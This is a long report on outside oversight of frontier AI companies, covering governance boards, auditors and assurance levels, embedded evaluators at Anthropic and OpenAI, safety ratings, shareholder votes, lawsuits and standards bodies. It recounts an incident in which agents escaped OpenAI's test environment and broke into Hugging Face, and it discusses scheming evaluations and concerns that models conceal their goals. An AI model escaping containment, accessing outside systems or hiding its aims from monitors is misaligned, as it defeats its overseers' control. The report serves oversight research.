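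Much of this would be familiar work. The event has already happened, and the student can provide a transcript. The company has probably published rules on political even-handedness, so the panel can check whether the refusal broke them. If the company says it was respecting local law, the panel can ask whether that was a proportionate reason to refuse. The panel would have some support for using human rights law here. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first detailed resolution devoted to AI, which affirms that international law applies to the design and use of these systems. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* welcomes the resolution but finds that it falls short in several ways.

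When Meta's board rules on a post, Meta can remove or restore it, and everyone can see that it has complied. An order for a chatbot to write one poem would be almost useless, because the same model can answer the same question differently and may write the poem if the student asks again. An AI company's board would need to order a change in the model's general behaviour, for instance that it refuse jokes about all heads of state at similar rates, and then send the same requests hundreds of times to check. Under Meta's system, such a change would count as policy, on which Meta's board can only advise. An AI company that copied Meta's division between binding rulings and recommendations would therefore give its board very little power.

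An AI board would also miss many of the worst cases if it waited for appeals. Strangers saw the curtain post and reported it, but conversations with chatbots are private. A user whom a chatbot has flattered into a terrible decision may feel grateful to it, and a user who has died by suicide cannot appeal. The board would need to accept complaints from relatives and open cases itself, perhaps by reviewing samples of conversations with the names removed.

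### A decision to release a model

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Its tests suggest the model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, but managers believe their safeguards will block nearly every request for such help. They ask the board whether they may release it.

Here the panel must examine a forecast rather than an event, and the people best able to explain the forecast work for the company. If the managers had not asked, no outsider would have known there was a decision to appeal. Human rights law protects life, but it does not set an acceptable chance of catastrophe in return for better medicines. The board also could not publish its full reasons, because a precise account of how the safeguards fail would help people trying to get around them. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast, doubted that any body would easily find the expertise, time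 and resources for decisions on this scale.

Mistakes would also be harder to undo. If a board wrongly removes a post, the company can restore it the next day. If a board wrongly approves a model and the company publishes the files needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. If the board wrongly blocks a model, the company may lose months of revenue and fall behind its rivals. That would test the company's promise to obey the board much more than anything Meta has faced.

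A board would need several extra powers to do this job. The company would have to refer every major model to it well before launch and agree by contract not to release the model until the board had ruled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework that lacked this safeguard. A government centre would test each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore be a weak check. A private board that usually takes months would be even more likely to miss a deadline, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to send it the paperwork late.

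The board and the company would also have to agree in advance on how much danger was too much, so that members did not have to invent a standard just before a launch. Members would need evidence from technical examiners who did not depend on the company's approval. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others set out terms for such examiners in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings.

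A board without these powers could still review releases afterwards. Each year it could choose one model, establish what the managers knew when they approved it, and publish a judgement on whether they had followed their own safety policy. The ruling would come too late to affect that model's release, but the managers preparing the next one would know that outsiders might read their emails.

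## Outside auditors and evaluators with access to the company

A board deciding whether a company may release a model needs facts it can trust, so someone outside the company has to run the model, read its training records and question the people who built it. An auditor is an outside body that does this work, using information the public does not have to check the company's claims against a standard.

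The best-known organisation doing such work on frontier AI is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free use of them. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on the methods and rules that auditors should follow. Its leader, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing whole companies. Some of its 48 authors work for METR and other evaluators, so they have an interest in companies commissioning more of this work.

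### How to check a safety claim

Before any testing, the company and the auditor have to agree on a claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "Our models are safe" is too vague. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that covertly work against their developers, gives better examples in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It wants developers to be able to say that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally, and that someone would notice the reasoning behind an attempt.

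The two sides also need a standard for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would judge the company against its own policies, any regulations that apply and industry best practice. They would let auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

The auditor then negotiates access with the company. Their contract should state what the auditor may examine, how the auditor should store it and who settles disputes. Auditors can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on laptops the company controls. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

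Testing may include switching off a model's safeguards to see the worst it could do, or rerunning the company's own tests to check the results. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures. The company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them.

The company may correct factual errors in an auditor's report but should have no influence on its conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report had claimed about AI automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A verdict like this means that the company has not adequately supported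 its claim, which is different from finding that the model is dangerous.

Auditors also need to repeat their reviews as models and reports change. METR later updated this review and reached the same verdict. It specified that the report and review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. For another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy and published separate reviews of the February and March versions. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding lapse automatically once the facts it depends on change, which can happen within days for a frontier model.

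### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor sees | How long it takes | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, from outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and no glaring gap separates the company's policies from its documents |
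| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of important systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Months at least | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its own procedure for this release |
| AAL-3, high | All models' inner workings, all relevant staff, and major decisions as managers make them | Several years | The company has hidden no major training run |
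| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat |

A high level means that the auditor is confident in the findings, not that the company is safe. After an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

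At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. The auditor could honestly conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but more skilful testers might have found some. An AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, and can check that the tested model is the one customers use, but still assumes that nobody is lying. An AAL-3 auditor would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 would satisfy a sceptic who believed the company would exploit any chance to deceive. They designed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, for example to check that the United States and China are both keeping to a safety agreement, and expect that governments would have to take part.

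They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with computing bills in the billions. The bigger obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to do audits at the higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced.

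The lower levels share a weakness that Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, in which an accurate audit of one part of a company can give a false picture of the whole. An auditor may find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled while a riskier model, with wider permissions and fewer safeguards, runs on the company's own computers. Or the chatbot may have excellent defences against abusive customers while the model's files are easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their hardware and how managers make decisions.

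### From May to July at OpenAI

Agents that had left OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face, which showed how much an examiner of finished products can miss. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published their account on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In September, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, took up the case. Its *Key Risk Factors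 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity, but raises the graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. OpenAI had given some of them earlier versions since GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and hacking. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models can do harm inside a company long before their public release, and preventing it depends largely on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to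 warnings. Apollo concludes that evaluators must work inside the company.

Apollo has since become such an evaluator, so it had something to gain from this conclusion. OpenAI's own engineers already had full access and still took about two months, so an outsider with the same access might have been just as slow. The better argument for embedding an evaluator is that engineers have a product to finish, while an evaluator can spend a week on an odd signal that everyone else has put aside.

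### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed to giving embedded evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, and the company was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

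Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, which removes the most obvious reason for an auditor to be lenient. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove confidential information.

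METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR staff were there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The assessment resembles an AAL-2 audit in duration and access, although it addressed one question rather than the whole company.

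They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its broadest conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier pilot with four companies went better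 in this respect. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything important to the conclusions.

Anthropic's reason is serious. An account of exactly what speeds up AI research would help rivals go faster, which is the problem its chief executive says he wants to solve. But the public must then take METR's word in place of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, since METR has no shares to sell, but a second reader would help further. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, an oversight body receive the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself.

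The assessment also showed how private access helps evaluators check a company's public claims. In August, Anthropic had written publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of this claim with the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but nobody without the private version could have known that it gave readers the wrong impression.

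### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR and two research organisations, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

The terms differ considerably among the four, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of them at length. Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report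 mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might one day want such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may reveal that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings,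 which are a real danger when evaluators quote informal conversations, but a company would rather not confirm some of the most useful things its employees can tell an evaluator.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because access that depends on each project's needs is not the same as an employee's access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House pact and did not mention the pledge. It also described them as a first phase, so wider access may follow.

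### What employees may tell an evaluator

Unlike an outside tester, an embedded evaluator can interview employees. This is one of the main advantages of being embedded, but the interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk.

Suppose a company fires a safety researcher for passing confidential information to an evaluator, and the researcher replies that talking to evaluators was part of the job. Outsiders could not tell who was right without seeing the messages and the company's policies.

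Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule during an otherwise permitted conversation. A company with trade secrets must be able to enforce such rules. But even if the dismissal was justified, the remaining researchers might hesitate before answering an evaluator's next question.

A company would help both sides by stating clearly in writing what staff may discuss with evaluators and that it won't punish them for doing so. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for employees to warn auditors that the company is withholding something.

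### A supervisor who could say stop

None of these evaluators can stop a company from doing anything. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose turning the evaluator into a supervisor in *Who Can Say No?*.

They would pay the supervisor's team from a pool to which every participating company contributes, so that no company pays its own examiners. An independent body, which nobody has yet founded, would run the pool. If the team found a problem, it would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the company's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person on the supervisor's side, who did not report to the chief executive, would have authority to stop three kinds of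 action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- allowing autonomous agents to operate outside a closed test environment

If such a supervisor had been at OpenAI in May 2026, the team would have had a reason to ask about the strange traffic and a deadline for getting an answer. Its authority to order a stop might not have helped, because the third item on the list covers a decision to let agents out, and nobody at OpenAI had made one. The agents left by themselves. The supervisor would also need the power to suspend a test already running. How well a stop works also depends on understanding the problem, which in this case took until July.

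Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee several ways a company could weaken the arrangement. It could write the list of actions so that no real decision met the thresholds, or let the exceptions to access grow until they covered whatever mattered most. If it could choose the supervisor's staff or end the contract, the supervisor would be independent in name only. They would also limit the supervisor's power by giving the company a fast right of appeal and keeping emergency stops short unless the independent body extends them. The supervisor's decisions not to act would also be recorded, because failing to intervene can do as much harm as intervening rashly.

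A company that signed up alone would risk having to halt while its rivals carried on. The paper suggests that the stops should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do once enough countries ratify them. This is sensible, but it lets every company wait for the others. As a much smaller first step, the paper suggests that each company publish who inside and outside it can stop what, and who can override them. Each company should also publish how long it took to build each new generation of its models and how long an independent team took to check it. Publishing this would not slow a company down, so a company that refused would have trouble blaming competition.

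### Questions an audit cannot settle

An auditor with enough access can determine whether a claim is true, or at least how well the evidence supports it. METR did this when it estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Even if its estimate of a doubling is exactly right, people can still disagree about whether a doubling is acceptable. Some will expect faster cures for diseases, and others will worry that the company is moving faster than it can check its own work. More interviews would not resolve this disagreement, and neither group has given METR's staff a mandate to settle it.

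An audit could accurately report how fast a company is building AI systems that take over the work of AI researchers, but it cannot determine whether building them is right when most of the people affected have had no say.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because auditors have to make value judgements before they can measure anything. Apollo chose to look for models that undermine their developers, not models that users become addicted to, although Brundage and colleagues include addiction among the risks an audit should cover. Someone must also decide how much help with a cyberattack counts as dangerous. If the auditor makes that choice without saying so, a decision about acceptable risk looks like a technical result. A good report states the threshold and who chose it, so that others can object.

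The people who have to decide what is acceptable need the whole report. Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted version to the company's executives and directors, and in some cases to a regulator. The executives and directors have a business to run, so unless a regulator also receives the report, no recipient represents the people who would bear the risk.

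## Ratings, campaigns and lawsuits that need no company's consent

An auditor can work inside a company only as long as the company allows it. Raters, campaigning shareholders and people who sue don't need the company's permission, and it can't end their work by refusing to pay. But they usually see much less than an auditor, and they have to persuade others, such as customers, other investors or a judge, to act on what they find.

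### Three ways to grade a company

Three recent ratings of AI companies measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers safety practice in general, from tests for dangerous abilities to military sales. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), produced at the research nonprofit SaferAI, grades only the policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) rates companies on the evidence that they have kept eight promises first made to the Biden administration in 2023.

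| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Criteria | 37 indicators in six areas | 65 weighted criteria | 30 yes-or-no indicators |
| Evidence | Public material and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026 | The safety frameworks alone | The companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024 |
| Highest score | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% |
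| Lowest score | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% |
| Typical score | D- (median) | 18% (median) | 53% (mean) |

These scores are not comparable. Anthropic got 80 per cent from Wang and colleagues, who gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, but 34 per cent from Stelling and colleagues, who adapted their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on each company for the index and sent a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for preparing for AI that could match or exceed human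 abilities.

Letting experts choose the weights makes sense when nobody knows which safeguard matters most, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. Some indicators also measure something other than safety. A company earns credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a careful company could reasonably decline to do either.

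Stelling and colleagues gave a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can argue about the particular passage. They marked down vague language, such as saying that a company "may consider" pausing. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, which suggests that the marking was not too harsh for a young industry.

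Wang and colleagues had more trouble with the promises themselves. Two members of the team independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 points. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise of "protecting children" that did not specify what a company had to do.

### Good documents and poor conduct

A rater who sees only published material may reward good documents over good conduct. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version. Stelling and colleagues report all this, but they rated each framework as written, and xAI scored above the median for both identifying and analysing risks.

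Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the same study because its framework contained more explicit promises. AI Lab Watch, a rating also based on safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

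A company that publishes little may get a worse score than it deserves. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files needed to run a model, but a zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence of protection. A company might protect its weights well but not publish how, for fear of helping thieves. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two-thirds of the marks.

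The Future of Life Institute depends less on companies' own accounts because it uses investigative journalism as well as company documents. For example, its reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for suppressing dissent. The institute still has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which only someone with inside access could check.

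### Do companies respond to their grades?

It is unclear whether a grade has ever changed a frontier company's decision. In its fourth index, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. The companies must have known from the earlier indexes that somebody would notice. Anthropic still ranked first and can truthfully advertise that. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable alternative.

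Meta is the company most likely to have improved under public pressure. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, and those deadlines are at least as likely to explain Meta's improvement.

One rater, SaferAI, clearly did influence a framework, but by helping to write it. The framework belonged to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and SaferAI then ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and publish the reasons for their ratings, so readers can check whether they were generous.

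Ratings probably have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that an older index of technology companies gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. Stelling and colleagues cite evidence that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. A talented engineer who considers a grade when choosing between two job offers may therefore put more pressure on a company than the rater can.

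### Shareholders and the founders' votes

Shareholders can press a listed company by putting a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a change in oversight, and even a majority vote usually doesn't bind the board. Some proposals come from religious investors. In June 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records a resolution of this kind, which would have the committee consider risks to users' human rights.

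The church plan's proposal won 3.7 per cent of the vote. The other nine shareholder proposals at the meeting also failed, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

Investors are filing more shareholder proposals about AI, but support for them is falling. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026 (*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The most popular proposal in 2026, which asked Amazon how it would meet its climate targets despite the energy its data centres use, won 18.4 per cent. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that all three companies opposed proposals on this subject, arguing that they already disclosed enough. A proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council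 at Amazon got 0.001 per cent.

Founders' voting power explains part of these results. Through special shares with ten votes each, founders hold about 53 per cent of the votes at Alphabet and 61 per cent at Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the company's other shareholders voted by assuming that every ten-vote share sided with the board. On this estimate, 96 per cent of the other shareholders' votes supported a proposal for equal voting rights, compared with 31 per cent in the official count. Mercy Investment, a Catholic investor, was one of the proposal's two lead filers.

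But the AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. The most popular, on oversight of the data used to train AI, would have received about 38 per cent, and the church plan's proposal 11.5 per cent. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Investors may also profit from the rapid development that some of these proposals would restrain.

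Companies also found it easier to keep proposals off the ballot in 2026. Staff at the US securities regulator largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals that season. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, four of which still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Across the American market, investors submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951 the year before, and only about 7 per cent of those that reached a vote passed, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

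Alphabet may have made one concession by creating a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. It later cited the committee as a reason to reject the church plan's proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal led Alphabet to create the committee, but its only evidence is the timing, and Alphabet may have wanted the committee anyway.

Public shareholders have no better prospects at Anthropic, where the founders' single share can outvote all of theirs.

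### Refusing to invest or to buy

An investor can also refuse to own a company's shares. Some large pension and sovereign wealth funds keep exclusion lists, typically for makers of products such as tobacco or cluster bombs. An exclusion can embarrass a company, and if enough funds join in, raising money may become more expensive for it. But somebody else usually buys the shares, and the fund that sold them loses its vote.

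Rules based on products also fit AI badly, because the same model can draft emails and select military targets. A fund would probably need a rule against conduct such as releasing models without outside tests, and reliable evidence that a company had done this. It is unclear whether any fund has excluded a frontier AI company over the safety of its models.

Customers can act faster than funds because they can cancel a subscription in a minute. But when they rushed to Anthropic's app after its dispute with the Department of Defense, they rewarded a decision the company had already made. Although that may encourage similar decisions, it doesn't show that customers have made a frontier company reverse a decision.

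### Asking a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen (a consumer advocacy group), the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). These private groups have no authority over the companies, but any court order would bind the companies under existing law, whether or not they had agreed to any oversight.

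The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The law is broad enough that the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a statute on AI, but they must persuade a judge that it already covers practices its drafters didn't foresee.

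Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, and also points to cyberattacks and other harm by AI systems. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable. This is an effective use of public statements, but if candid warnings help people sue, executives may give fewer of them.

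Private parties who sue under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may be able to count staff time they diverted to fighting it, as California's Supreme Court has allowed an organisation to do before. They will find it harder to show that a court should act now against a disaster that may never happen. Families who have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides can point to a particular death and conversation, whereas the nonprofits want to prevent a future harm to everyone.

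A judge would also have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Even a complete victory would leave DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other companies outside the case free to continue. The defendants could reasonably say that the court's order had let rivals with worse safety grades take the lead.

According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, so it was too early for the suit to have changed a company's decision. The suit could produce useful information even if the plaintiffs lose. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which a rater who suspects that a company's safety report is misleading cannot do.

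## Shared standards boards and private overseers licensed by government

A company that accepts strict oversight alone may fall behind rivals that refuse it. A body that covers all the leading companies reduces this risk, because each company knows the others face the same demands. Some of these bodies only write guidance, while others would inspect companies under a government licence, which would make them a form of co-regulation.

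### A forum without inspectors

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the nonprofit Partnership on AI in 2016 and split the seats on its first board equally between companies and outsiders. Universities, media organisations and campaign groups later joined. Companies and charitable foundations fund it. In 2023 it published guidance on labelling AI-generated media and on releasing large models safely.

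Companies decide whether to follow this guidance. The partnership has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. At most it could end a company's membership, which would do the company little harm. Because the partnership depends on agreement, it also tends to give advice that no large member strongly dislikes. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership was changing its member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the partnership did not.

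The forum is more useful for drafting, since engineers from rival companies seldom meet campaigners anywhere else. It still does this work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) links to the forum's work on checking AI systems as an example of guidance from civil society, although companies founded the forum and help fund it.

### A standard written like accounting rules

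Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks AI companies have already built much of what good oversight needs. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But no company can supply independent proof that it followed its own procedures. Gadinis therefore proposes a written standard for frontier companies and a corps of auditors to check that each company meets it (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

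He takes the design from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was more or less a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and took their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

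Gadinis prefers this to a government agency because of the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. By his account, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so a president could dismiss an AI regulator for being too strict, or too lenient, with a particular company. Experts on a private board would be harder for a president to influence. They would write the standard, auditors would check each company, and the regulators' only role would be to approve the experts.

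The board itself would not punish anyone, so it would depend on others for enforcement. In accounting, most of the pressure comes from governments. The London club reformed because the SEC withheld recognition, and companies follow the standards because the law requires it. An AI board would need similar backing, perhaps from government departments that refused to buy from a company without a clean audit. Independence from politicians is also a matter of degree. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the accounting board skipped its usual consultation and took only days to relax a rule on how banks report losses.

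The other difficulty is deciding what the standard should require. Accountants had centuries of practice at recording transactions before 1973, but evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know about an AI system are "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. A new board could start with procedures, such as which tests a company must run before a launch and who must approve the results. An auditor can check these procedures fairly easily, but a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

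### A regulator that the industry pays for

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds and the SEC supervises. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, called the Frontier AI Standards Body. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

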